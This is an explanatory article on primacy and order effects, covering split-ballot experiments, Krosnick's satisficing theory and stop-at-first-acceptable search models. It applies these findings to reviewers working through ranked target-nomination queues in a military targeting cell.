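# Satisficing, time pressure and low information as amplifiers of primacy effects

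## What primacy effects are and how they are measured

A primacy effect is a tendency to favour whatever comes first. People filling in a paper questionnaire, for example, are often a little more likely to tick an answer when it appears near the top of the list than when it appears near the bottom. Survey researchers study the tendency because it distorts polls, but it may matter much more where people rush through long lists and then act on the result.

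One such place is a military targeting cell, the staff team that develops, checks, orders and forwards target nominations. A target nomination is a proposal, from a person or a machine, to consider a person or object for attack. Software that produces nominations can display them as a ranked queue, a list ordered by a priority or confidence score.

Suppose a reviewer in such a cell has one hour to get through two hundred nominations, or eighteen seconds each. Is the reviewer more likely to approve a nomination near the top of the queue than the evidence in its file warrants? We can't tell from approval records alone, because if the score is any good, the nominations at the top are stronger, and a careful reviewer with unlimited time would approve more of them too. The primacy effect is the advantage that remains when the nominations stay the same and only their positions change, so measuring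 it requires an experiment that changes their order.

### Order effects, and two kinds of order

An order effect is a change in judgments or choices that comes only from the order of the material. It is a primacy effect if it favours what comes first and a recency effect if it favours what comes last. Survey researchers mostly study a narrower case, the response order effect. *Response order effects in the Youth Tobacco Survey* (Batra, Gray and colleagues, 2014) defines this as a change in answers to closed-ended questions (questions with a fixed set of answers) caused by varying the order of those answers.

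*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review that cites research on response order going back to 1927, noted that some studies had found primacy, some recency and some no effect. Much of this disagreement is resolved by separating lists that people see from lists that people hear. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives pollsters the resulting rule of thumb that people lean towards later items on the telephone and towards items near the top on forms they fill in themselves. A reviewer reading a ranked queue on a screen is in a similar position to someone filling in a form, so primacy is the effect to worry about.

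Primacy effects can come from list order or evidence order. List order is the order of the options or cases a person chooses among or reviews. If the fish on a restaurant menu sells better at the top than at the bottom, with the same description and price, that is a primacy effect of list order. Evidence order is the order of the pieces of information about a single option or case. *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, a psychology paper, gives an example from earlier work on impressions, in which a stranger is described as "self-disciplined, logical, intelligent, gloomy, cynical, moody". People who get the traits in that order think better of the person than people who get the same traits with the unflattering ones first.

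A targeting cell has both a list order and an evidence order. The list order is each nomination's rank in the queue. The evidence order is the sequence of information inside a file, which might open with an intercepted phone call and leave until the last line the fact that the phone changed hands a month ago. A reviewer could be unaffected by a nomination's rank and still be misled by the layout of its file, or the reverse.

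The distinction between list order and evidence order matters in practice because a result about one does not carry over to the other. With list order, a person may never get to the later options. With evidence order, the person is usually judging a single case, and the earliest facts do not always get the most weight. Krosnick describes how people reading the introduction to a survey question presume that background comes first and the important part afterwards, and so give more weight to what they read last. That is a recency effect of evidence order, and it occurs on a visible page, where list order would be expected to produce primacy.

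Some order effects favour neither the start nor the end of a list. Krosnick mentions contrast, in which a middling option can look worse straight after a very plausible one and better straight after an implausible one. In a queue that runs from strong to weak, however, nearly every nomination comes just after a stronger one, so contrast, if it operates there at all, would disadvantage everything below the top and look much like primacy in the results.

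### The split-ballot experiment

The standard way to measure an order effect is the split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly divide a sample into two halves and give each half a different version of the same question. NORC, an American survey research organisation, gives an example in *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024). One half got a question on sexual orientation that began with "Lesbian or gay", and the other half got the same question beginning with "Straight, that is, not lesbian or gay".

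Random assignment makes it possible to measure the effect of order even though each person sees only one order. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, the two halves are alike, on average, in age, opinions, patience and everything else. Pew Research Center therefore treats them as essentially identical and attributes a significant difference between their answers to the difference between the versions. When the versions differ only in order, any such difference can be attributed to order.

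The measure is a subtraction:

primacy effect = share choosing an option when it is first − share choosing it when it is last

The result is in percentage points. A positive number means primacy, a negative one recency, and zero means no net effect of order.

In a hypothetical example, a town uses a printed form to ask 400 residents whether to repair the library or the swimming pool first. Half of them, chosen at random, get a form with the library listed at the top, and the other half get one with the pool at the top.

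| Answer | Library on top (200 people) | Pool on top (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 116 (58%) | 100 (50%) |
| Pool | 84 (42%) | 100 (50%) |

The library gets 58 percent when it is first and 50 percent when it is last, a primacy effect of 8 points. The pool gets 50 percent when first and 42 percent when last, also 8 points. The two effects must be equal when there are only two options and the researcher excludes people who decline to answer, because everyone who does not pick one option picks the other. With three or more options, the effect can differ from one option to another, so the researcher must calculate it separately for each.

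The 8-point difference is a net figure, so order may have swayed more than 8 percent of the residents. Suppose 20 percent choose whatever is at the top, 12 percent choose whatever is at the bottom, and the rest give the same answer in either order. The library then gains 20 points and loses 12 when it moves from the bottom to the top, a net gain of 8, although order decided the answers of nearly a third of the town. A result of zero can therefore mean that order affects nobody, or that it affects two groups of equal size in opposite directions. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, raise the second possibility for questions that lead some listeners to decide early and others to wait for the last option.

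Chance can also produce a difference between two random halves of a sample, even if order has no effect. With numbers like these and 200 people in each half, the standard error of the difference, meaning its typical random variation, is about 5 points, and a gap of 8 points or more in either direction would occur by chance roughly one time in nine. With 1,000 people in each half, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for a gap that large. Putting a 3-point effect two standard errors away from zero takes about 2,200 people in each half. A single small experiment that reports no order effect has often just failed to detect one.

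Studies don't all subtract in the same direction, so the sign of an effect is easy to misread. Holbrook and colleagues subtract an option's share when it is first from its share when it is last, so a positive number means recency. Batra and colleagues subtract the percentages on the standard questionnaire from those on the test version, so a negative number means primacy for an option that moved from first to last. The town's 8 points would be −8 under either convention.

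The experiment does not show how many residents really want the library repaired first. It could be 58 percent, 50 percent or something else, since the form with the pool on top is no more neutral than the other. Pollsters usually deal with this by shuffling the options for each respondent. Pew Research Center notes that this does not eliminate order effects but spreads the bias randomly across the options. That is good enough for a pollster who wants an average over thousands of people. It would be less adequate in a targeting cell, where each decision concerns a particular person or building and an error in favour of one nomination does not cancel an error against another.

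The same subtraction works for a targeting cell, with one change. Survey respondents normally pick one answer from the list, but a reviewer can approve or reject every nomination. The measure is therefore how often reviewers approve a given nomination at the top of their queue, minus how often they approve the same nomination at the bottom. Approval rates need not add up to 100 percent, so a gain at the top does not have to be a loss elsewhere. Reviewers might approve too many nominations at the top of the queue and judge the rest well, or judge the top well and reject too many of the rest. The difference in approval rates would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires an independent standard of which nominations deserved approval, which an opinion poll does not have.

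### Simon's idea of satisficing

The usual explanation for why position matters, even to someone who can see the whole list, starts from Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which was not about questionnaires, criticized the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows all his alternatives, can put a value on every outcome and picks the alternative with the highest value. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, such calculations in any choice of real complexity. He proposed a much simpler procedure, in which an outcome has a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. The person looks at the alternatives one at a time and takes the first that scores 1.

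His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Suppose he receives three offers, of $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order. He turns down the first, takes the second and never hears the third. If the order were reversed, he would get $25,000. The difference comes entirely from the order of the offers and the point at which he stops, not from misjudging any offer or preferring early ones. The acceptance threshold is the level of quality at which a person stops searching and takes the current option.

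Simon foresaw the objection that a rational house seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Part of his reply was that the seller may have to answer each offer before the next one comes in. This reply is good for houses but weaker for lists, because a person with a list on paper or on a screen can look at all of it and go back, and only the effort of reading stops them. Hard questions, time pressure and fatigue affect how heavy that effort is for a given person at a given moment.

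Simon suggested that the threshold rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a long run of poor offers makes the seller less choosy. He did not think of the rule as laziness. He worked out the best acceptance price for each day of the sale and showed that calculating it requires almost complete information about the chances of every later offer. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price.

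The satisficing rule predicts primacy only if people start at the top of the list, because it says that they take the first satisfactory alternative they examine. Simon acknowledged that, without a theory of the order in which a chess player looks at moves, one cannot say which of two winning moves he will choose. In their experimental study *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin state formally that data on final choices alone can test the model only under the assumption that the order of search never changes. People who read upwards from the bottom and stopped at the first satisfactory option would produce a recency effect by the same rule.

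Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, in a follow-up to the 1955 paper, where he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". Satisficing has since meant settling for an answer that is good enough instead of working to find the best one. Krosnick later applied the term to survey respondents who settle for a passable answer to save effort, and made it the basis of a theory of when order effects should be strong.

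## How satisficing produces primacy in surveys

The psychologist Jon Krosnick began with the work required to answer a survey question well. Like many survey researchers of the time, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided this work into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, integrate them into a judgment, and report that judgment by choosing one of the answers offered.

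A council might send out a form asking which of eight services most needs more money. To answer carefully, a resident has to decide whether "needs" means that the service is bad or that it is underfunded, remember the state of the roads last winter and the library's opening hours, weigh these against each other, and find the option that best matches their judgment. This takes a lot of effort, and the form may contain forty more questions.

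Krosnick uses "optimizing" to mean doing all four steps thoroughly. People may optimize because they like expressing their views, enjoy an intellectual challenge, or want to help a government make better policy. But some agree to take part more or less automatically or because somebody requires them to, and others run out of goodwill after the first few questions. Krosnick's *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991) is about how these people answer as the survey continues.

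In weak satisficing, a respondent goes through all four steps of answering a question but with less care, and gives the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, the respondent reads the question superficially, skips retrieval and integration, and picks an answer that will look reasonable or picks one arbitrarily. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) places optimizing and strong satisficing at the two ends of a continuum, with degrees of carelessness in between.

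Krosnick attributes order effects in lists to weak satisficing. He links strong satisficing to other habits, such as saying "don't know", giving every item the same rating, or choosing at random. Primacy therefore need not keep growing as people care less. Someone who chooses at random is as likely to pick the last option as the first. A reviewer who approves every nomination without thinking also shows no primacy, although their decisions are worse than those of a reviewer who favors earlier nominations.

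### Difficulty, ability and motivation

According to the theory, people satisfice more when the task is hard and when their ability or motivation is low. Difficulty depends on the question's wording, how much the respondent has to remember, and the setting, such as how fast an interviewer reads and whether there are distractions. Ability depends on skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and whether the respondent has already formed an opinion, so it can vary from question to question. Motivation depends on whether people enjoy thinking, whether the topic matters to them, whether they expect the survey to have useful consequences, and how tired they are.

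Krosnick's 1991 paper combines the three in a ratio, which Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a systematic review of the research, write as follows:

p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. Krosnick allowed that the effects of the three factors might add up, but he thought it more likely that they multiply. To see the difference, suppose that able respondents satisfice half as often as less able ones, that motivated respondents satisfice half as often as unmotivated ones, and that the hard question is three times as difficult as the easy one.

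| Respondent | Satisfices on the easy question | Satisfices on the hard question | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and motivated | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Able or motivated, but not both | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Neither able nor motivated | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

Because the factors multiply, the hard question raises satisficing most where ability and motivation are already low, and either of those two can partly make up for a lack of the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. If the factors were added instead, the hard question would raise satisficing by the same number of points in every row.

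The ratio in the formula cannot be a literal probability, because doubling the difficulty of the hard question would put the bottom row at 120 percent. The three weights also reduce to a single constant, a₁/(a₂ × a₃), so they cannot make motivation matter more than ability, or the reverse. Difficulty and motivation have no natural units either. A survey can test little beyond whether difficulty has a larger effect on some people than on others.

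If order doesn't affect optimizers, the primacy effect is the share of people who satisfice times the advantage that the top position has among them. The library's 8-point gain in the hypothetical town could arise if 20 percent of people satisfice and are 40 points more likely to choose the library when it is at the top. A small effect in the whole sample can therefore come from a very large one among satisficers.

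### Why the top of a visible list gains

Someone answering a printed question normally starts at the top and considers the options one at a time. A weak satisficer can then stop at the first option that seems reasonable, like Simon's house seller. Because questionnaire writers mostly offer reasonable options, the satisficer tends to stop early in the list.

Early options can also have an advantage when respondents read the whole list. Krosnick draws on research showing that people who consider a possibility tend to look for reasons in its favour. Respondents are fresh when they do this for the first option. By the fifth, they are tiring and thoughts about the first four are getting in the way, so they consider it more superficially and find fewer reasons in its favour.

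The two explanations predict much the same answers in a split-ballot experiment when all the options are plausible, but different answers when one is not. A person who stops at the first acceptable option passes over a bad one wherever it appears. A person who thinks hardest about the early options scrutinizes a bad one most when it comes first, and Krosnick points out that if it is implausible enough, even someone inclined to accept it will find no reason to. Coming first could then hurt its chances, so the theory does not predict that the top position helps every option.

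Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, also mention that early options may set the standard by which people interpret the later ones. This could produce primacy without any laziness, and making the task easier would be less likely to remove it.

They expected primacy to be most common when the list is long and several options seem about equally good. Choosing the best of many similar options takes a lot of effort for little gain.

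### Why a spoken list works the other way

A listener cannot dwell on the first option because the interviewer is already reading out the second. The interviewer pauses only after the last option, which is then fresh in memory and has the listener's full attention, so the same search for favourable reasons now benefits the end of the list. A listener could go back to the first option and work forward, but that takes more effort than starting with what is still in mind, and satisficers try to avoid effort.

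People remember both the beginning and the end of a long list, so Krosnick expects mostly recency, with some primacy, when the list is spoken. For visible lists, he expects only primacy.

In his 1999 review, Krosnick cites seven studies that found an order effect in visible lists, and all seven found primacy. Nearly all the effects in spoken lists were recency. These counts leave out experiments that found no effect, so they are good evidence of the direction of order effects but little evidence of how often they occur.

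Rating scales, which run along a single dimension such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", are an exception. Two studies in which interviewers read scales aloud found primacy. Krosnick's explanation is that most people's opinions cover a range of the scale rather than a point, and that they judge each step quickly as they hear it, so they choose the first step within the range.

### Thirteen qualities on a card

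Krosnick and Alwin tested the theory on the 1984 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Interviewers handed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were most desirable. Two thirds of the respondents got the standard card, which began with good manners and ended with being a good student. The other third got the same list in reverse. After dropping people with incomplete answers, Krosnick and Alwin had 905 respondents for the standard order and 446 for the reversed one.

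The table gives the results for the eight qualities that moved by six places or more.

| Quality | Place on standard card | Chose it, standard card | Place on reversed card | Chose it, reversed card | Gain from the earlier place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% | 16.3 points |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 19.1% | 12 | 14.6% | 4.5 |
| Honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% | 17.3 |
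| Neat and clean | 4 | 6.6% | 10 | 7.4% | −0.8 |
| Responsible | 10 | 34.1% | 4 | 33.4% | −0.7 |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% | 14.6 |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 17.9% | 2 | 24.9% | 7.0 |
| Good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% | 9.9 |

"Good manners" was more than two and a half times as popular at the top of the card as at the bottom, a gap of about eight standard errors. It ranked fifth among the qualities by popularity on one card and eleventh on the other.

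All six qualities that moved between the first three places and the last three were chosen more often when they were near the top. The popularity of the two that moved between fourth and tenth place did not change. Respondents had to name three qualities, and the advantage went to the first three on the card, as one would expect if some people took the first three that would do. Honesty gained 17 points and trying hard to succeed gained less than 5, whereas simply ticking the top of the list would have raised all three by the same amount. People seem to have been readier to accept an early option if they already found it attractive, so this looks more like weak satisficing than strong.

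The survey also asked which three qualities were the least important, and order made almost no difference to the answers. Only good manners shifted significantly. It was named least important by 20.7 percent of respondents when it was at the top of the card and 25.8 percent when it was at the bottom, probably because so many people had already named it as important when it was at the top. Krosnick and Alwin explain the absence of an order effect by saying that respondents had three fewer qualities to consider and had already been through the list once. If that is right, reading a list once may remove most of the advantage of being at the top. But every respondent answered the questions in the same sequence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect disappeared because of the second reading or because choosing the worst differs from choosing the best.

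To see who was most susceptible to order effects, Krosnick and Alwin compared two groups. The less sophisticated had at most a high school education and got no more than six words right on a ten-word vocabulary test. The more sophisticated had been to college and got at least seven right. All six of the qualities at the ends of the card showed significant order effects in the less sophisticated group, but only one did in the more sophisticated group. Part of this contrast comes from different sample sizes, and for two of the six qualities the effect was somewhat larger among the more sophisticated. A direct test found a significant difference between the groups for four of the 13 qualities, one of which Krosnick and Alwin dismissed as meaningless because neither group showed an order effect on it. The evidence therefore favours the theory, but less clearly than the count of six against one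 suggests.

The experiment was also flawed because assignment to the two cards was not purely random, and the people who got the standard card were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effects look smaller than they were. This argument holds for good manners, because less educated Americans tend to put more weight on conformity. The group with the reversed card should therefore have valued good manners more, yet it chose them far less often. The argument does not hold for obedience to parents, which 30.7 percent of people chose when it was ninth on the standard card and 36.8 percent chose when it was fifth on the reversed card. Krosnick and Alwin count this as a primacy effect, but a less educated group would probably have chosen obedience more often wherever it was on the card.

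### 548 experiments by telephone

Holbrook and colleagues analyzed 548 split-ballot experiments from 149 telephone surveys that the Gallup Organization carried out between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two possible answers, and the samples averaged 853 people. Satisficing theory predicts recency effects in these surveys because respondents heard the options.

On average, an option gained 2.19 points from coming last. Recency was significant in 19.2 percent of the experiments and primacy in 1.8 percent, and most of the rest showed slight, nonsignificant effects in one direction or the other. Order effects in two-option telephone questions are real but usually small. The 13-item card produced much bigger ones, as expected with a longer list and several attractive options, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

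Holbrook and colleagues then asked what made the effect larger. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 1, based on its number of sentences and the length of its sentences and words. The results depended heavily on education.

| Respondents | Average recency effect | Rise in recency from the lowest to the highest possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 2.89 points | 28.05 points |
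| Finished high school | 2.62 | 21.34 |
| At least some college | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The figures in the last column describe an extreme case, since a question would have to be the hardest of all 548 on all three measures to score 1. The more important comparison is between the rows, which show that hard wording made order effects much stronger among people without a college education but had no detectable influence among those with one. Holbrook and colleagues called this the first support for the prediction that ability and difficulty interact.

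The data only partly match the ratio, which implies a steady increase as ability falls. They look more like a step, with a clear difference between people who had been to college and people who had not, but no significant difference between the two less educated groups. The estimate for the least educated is also imprecise, with a standard error of 11.6 points. The order each respondent heard was randomized, but the difficulty of the questions was not, so hard questions may have been about different subjects from easy ones.

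Recency grew by about 0.03 points with each earlier question, or around 2 points over a questionnaire of 78 questions, but there was no such trend among the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions. The average effect did not differ by age, though difficult wording affected people aged 65 and over more than younger people.

The strength of the recency effect also depended on the grammar of the question. Some questions make it clear that options will follow, as in "Which of the following...", while others seem complete before the options arrive, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Recency was 1.5 points weaker in questions of the Clinton kind, and 4.5 points weaker among the least educated. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that some listeners start forming an answer in the short pause after the first sentence and then accept the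 first option that matches it. Recordings of 71 interviews gave this some support. Interviewers paused for an average of 0.38 seconds before the options in a question of the Clinton kind and 0.32 seconds between the options in a question without such a break, but the difference narrowly missed significance. The result fits the idea that people favour the option they are considering when they start to think, which on a visible list is usually the one at the top.

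All of these results are about recency. They support the claim that hard questions make people with less education more susceptible to order effects, but none of the 548 experiments used a visible list or more than two options. Applying the results to a list on a screen therefore relies on the theory's prediction that visible lists produce primacy instead.

### How often the predictions hold

Roberts and colleagues collected 141 articles, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared the quality of survey answers across conditions relevant to satisficing. Of the articles that studied task difficulty, 74 percent found a significant effect, compared with 68 percent for motivation and 61 percent for ability. Order effects matched the theory's predictions more often than most other symptoms attributed to satisficing. Of 33 articles about them, 22 reported at least one effect in the predicted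 direction and 6 reported at least one in the opposite direction.

Support for the multiplicative form, which implies interactions everywhere, is weaker. Of the 64 articles that looked at more than one of the three factors and could have tested for an interaction, 32 reported one. This is not strong confirmation, and the proportion is hard to interpret, because some of the other articles may have tested for an interaction and not mentioned a null result, and journals are less likely to publish null results.

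Roberts and colleagues also noticed that when researchers fail to find the expected pattern, they tend to conclude that their respondents were not satisficing, not that the theory is wrong. Few studies measure satisficing directly. Most infer it from order effects and similar symptoms, then use it to explain those same symptoms, which is circular. The theory is on firmer ground where it predicts a result in advance, as it did with the direction of order effects in lists that respondents read and lists that they hear.

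The evidence is most awkward for the theory's claim about motivation. Krosnick's review describes a 1988 study he wrote with the sociologist Howard Schuman, which found that order effects were no stronger among people who considered the topic unimportant or were unsure of their opinions. Krosnick and Alwin's technical report *Satisficing* (1987) reports a similar result for a different symptom of satisficing. In the 1980 General Social Survey, respondents rated the 13 child qualities one by one, and almost 10 percent gave all of them the same rating. Less educated people made fewer distinctions, as the theory predicts. But parents made no more distinctions than people without children, although the subject presumably mattered more to them.

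This may reflect how motivation was measured more than motivation itself. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* (2023) notes that most studies of motivation have relied on people's own reports of how interested they are in the topic. People can be interested in a topic without wanting to answer a questionnaire about it carefully.

The evidence on pace was also mixed when Krosnick wrote his review. One study of spoken rating scales found that primacy was no stronger when interviewers read faster, even though a faster pace should make the task harder. Research on people who answer fast is more informative about the effect of pace.

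### Do people look longer at the early options?

Researchers cannot tell from answers alone whether respondents gave the later options less thought or never read them. Eye tracking, which uses a camera to record where a person is looking on a screen, gives more direct evidence. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded people's eye movements during a web survey and found that respondents spent more time on the first few options in a list than on the last ones.

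Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, gave 84 people rating scales that ran either from agree to disagree or from disagree to agree. Respondents did not read all the categories or give equal attention to the ones they read, which Höhne and Lenzner take as support for Krosnick's theory. The order had a fairly small effect on the answers, and the effect was more likely to appear on vertical scales than on horizontal ones. Someone who sees "strongly agree" at the top of a scale can guess what is at the bottom, so skipping the rest may be efficient rather than careless. A ranked queue is also vertical, but a reader cannot guess what is in the fortieth file from reading the first.

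A long look at an option can come from confusion as well as interest, so it does not necessarily mean the respondent is thinking favourably about it. Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021), in *Re-examining the middle means typical and the left and top means first*, tested the idea that people expect options to follow a logical order starting from the left or the top. When the options broke that order, respondents' eyes stopped on them more often, a sign of extra effort. Some long looks may also result from a decision the respondent has already made.

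Even so, eye movements help to separate the two explanations of primacy. Respondents who never look at the end of a list have stopped early, which can explain their choice without any favourable thinking about the first option, whereas those who read everything but linger at the top are thinking unevenly. Höhne and Lenzner's respondents left some categories unread, which points to stopping, at least on rating scales. Galesic and colleagues found that respondents spent extra time at the top of the list, which is compatible with both explanations.

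## Stopping at the first acceptable option

Early stopping favours the top of a list more when people are easily satisfied, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### The formula

Suppose that each option on a list is acceptable to the reader with probability p, and that the reader starts at the top and takes the first acceptable one. To end up with the option in position k, the reader has to reject the k − 1 options above it, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and then accept that one, which happens with probability p:

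probability of choosing position k = p(1 − p)^(k−1)

For a list of ten options, the results are as follows.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 1st option | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chooses 2nd option | 9% | 21% | 24% |
| Chooses 5th option | 6.6% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Chooses 10th option | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Finds nothing acceptable | 34.9% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| Average number of options read | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

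Moving an option from last place to first raises its chance of being chosen by 6 percentage points when p, the chance that any one option is acceptable, is 0.1. The gain is 29 points when p is 0.3 and 60 points when p is 0.6. First place is a bigger advantage when more of the options are acceptable, so a list of good options should produce more primacy than a list of poor ones.

Pressure can affect this reader in two ways. First, it can lower the acceptance threshold, which raises p. If a tired reader's p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the first option's share doubles and the tenth option's falls to almost zero.

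Time pressure also limits how many options a reader gets through. Suppose the probability p that an option is acceptable stays at 0.3, but there is only time to look at three of the ten. The first three options are still chosen by 30, 21 and 14.7 percent of readers, the other seven by none, and 34.3 percent of readers run out of time without finding anything acceptable. If those readers take the best of the three they have seen, the first option ends up with about 41 percent. If they take whatever they are looking at when time runs out, the third option gets 49 percent and becomes the most popular. A deadline therefore favours the options people reach, but not always the first one.

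Giving readers more time helps those who are running out of it, but not those who stop at an early option because it seems good enough.

### What the formula assumes

A simple model of this rule assumes that the options are equally good and that the reader goes from top to bottom, judges each option independently, keeps the same threshold throughout and never goes back. The last assumption matters most when standards are high. If each of ten options has a 10 percent chance of being acceptable, more than a third of readers reach the end without choosing. If they then go back and take the best of the ten, the first option keeps its 6-point advantage over the last. If they settle for the last option instead, it gets 39 percent of choices and the first gets 10 percent, which is a recency effect.

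Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, drop the assumption of equal merit. They give each option its own probability of being acceptable, which depends on how far its value is above or below the threshold. In their worked example, five options have values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and people who find none acceptable go back and choose by merit, with some random error. The table shows how often people choose the best option when they read it last and when they read it first.

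| Threshold | Choose the best option when it comes last | Choose the best option when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 8.3% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 63.6% | 63.6% |

The strength of the primacy effect among the same five options depends on how good an option must be for people to accept it. When this threshold is very low, nearly everyone takes the first or second option whatever it is, and the worst option gets 73 percent of the choices when it comes first. Order stops mattering when the threshold is very high, because people read all the options and then compare them.

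The formula also assumes that the reader needs only one option. A reviewer who can approve several nominations might stop after approving enough of them. If three are enough, the reviewer reaches the tenth nomination 46 percent of the time when p is 0.3, but only 2.5 percent of the time when p is 0.6. The formula does not apply to a reviewer who has to rule on every nomination, because that reviewer never stops early.

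### Why stopping can be sensible

Economists have worked out when a satisficer's fixed threshold is also the best policy. Suppose that looking at one more option costs c in effort, and that the reader can always return to the best one found so far. The best threshold t is the value at which another look would bring an average improvement of exactly c:

c = ∫ (v − t) f(v) dv, taken over all values v above t

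Here f(v) is how likely an option is to have value v. The sum excludes options worth less than t because the reader would ignore them and keep the current one.

The threshold t does not depend on how many options are left. With one left, the reader should look at it only if the best so far is worth less than t. With two left, a reader who already has something better than t would stop after the next look whatever it turned up, so they are in the same position as with one left, and the look isn't worth the effort. The same argument works back to the start of the list.

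If the options are sums of money that follow an exponential distribution with an average of $4 (many small amounts and a few large ones), the solution to the equation is p = c/$4. When the effort of judging an option is equivalent to 40 cents, the best threshold is about $9.20 and one option in ten is acceptable. At 80 cents, the threshold falls to about $6.40 and one in five is acceptable. Doubling the effort therefore doubles the chance that a person chooses the first option on the list.

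The theory therefore predicts that people will lower their standards when each option is harder to judge, but not when the list is longer.

### Sums of money in words

Caplin and colleagues tested these ideas on undergraduates at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written out as arithmetic, such as "four plus eight minus four", and students had to pick the largest. Since everyone prefers more money, the researchers knew which option was best, but the students had to work it out. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had either three or seven additions and subtractions.

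In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time and earned an average of $3.12 a round less than the maximum, a shortfall of 17 percent. With 40 options and seven operations in each sum, they missed it 65 percent of the time and earned $7.12 less than the maximum.

People who missed the best option could have stopped early, or read everything and got the arithmetic wrong. To distinguish these explanations, the second experiment, with 76 students, recorded provisional choices. Students could change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment they could not predict. This gave them a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected.

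The students' behaviour was consistent with reading one option at a time. When they switched, they nearly always moved to a larger amount, and 68 of the 76 did so more consistently than nearly all simulated students who switched at random. They also tended to keep searching while they held less than a certain amount and to stop once they held more. A single threshold for each type of list correctly described about 86 percent of these decisions when the sums were simple and 78 percent when they were complicated, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Caplin and colleagues estimated the thresholds from the same decisions, so these percentages somewhat overstate the model's accuracy.

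The rival explanations fit the results less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large amount immediately would have carried on looking, but they stopped early. If they had read the whole list and miscalculated, their typical error on the 40 simple sums would have had to be about $3.50, when the average option was worth only $4. Even with errors that large, simulated students failed on 25 percent of these lists, while real students failed on 38 percent.

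In the second experiment, a choice made late in the round was less likely to count, so the best policy was to lower the threshold as time passed. Caplin and colleagues found little sign that students did this. The students seem to have followed a rule of thumb, as Simon had suggested, rather than calculating the best policy for each situation.

### Do harder tasks lower standards?

The table shows how often students missed the best option in the first experiment and the thresholds that Caplin and colleagues estimated in the second. The last column converts each threshold into an approximate p, using the prize distribution.

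| Options | Operations in each sum | Missed the best option | Threshold | Share of amounts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $9.54 | 9% |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $6.36 | 20% |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $11.18 | 6% |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $9.95 | 8% |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $15.54 | 2% |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $10.84 | 7% |

More complicated sums lowered the threshold at every list length, as the theory predicts. Caplin and colleagues write in their introduction that thresholds rose with complexity, but their own estimates show a fall, and Caplin and Dean (2010) also report one in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*.

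Longer lists raised the threshold, which the theory does not predict. Choosing from 40 options is harder than choosing from 10, and students missed the best one more often, yet they held out for more money. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may be used to looking at more options when more are on offer, to learn what is available, and may bring this habit into the laboratory even though they already have that information there.

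Harder tasks therefore lowered standards when each option took more work to judge, but not when there were more options. Under the formula, a top-down reader would choose the first of ten complicated sums about 20 percent of the time and the first of forty simple sums about 2 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Krosnick and Alwin's expectation that long lists produce the most primacy, at least if lower standards are the cause. A long list can still hurt the options at the bottom if the reader runs out of time before reaching them.

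### Readers who start at the top

Caplin and colleagues classified 53 percent of the students in the second experiment as top-down readers, because their selections followed the order of the screen much more closely than chance would produce. These students' probability of finding the best option fell by about 3 percentage points for each place further down the screen it appeared. For the others, the drop was about 1 point and not statistically significant. Moving the best option ten places down would thus lower a top-down reader's probability of finding it by roughly 30 points, assuming, as the estimate does, that every step down has the same effect.

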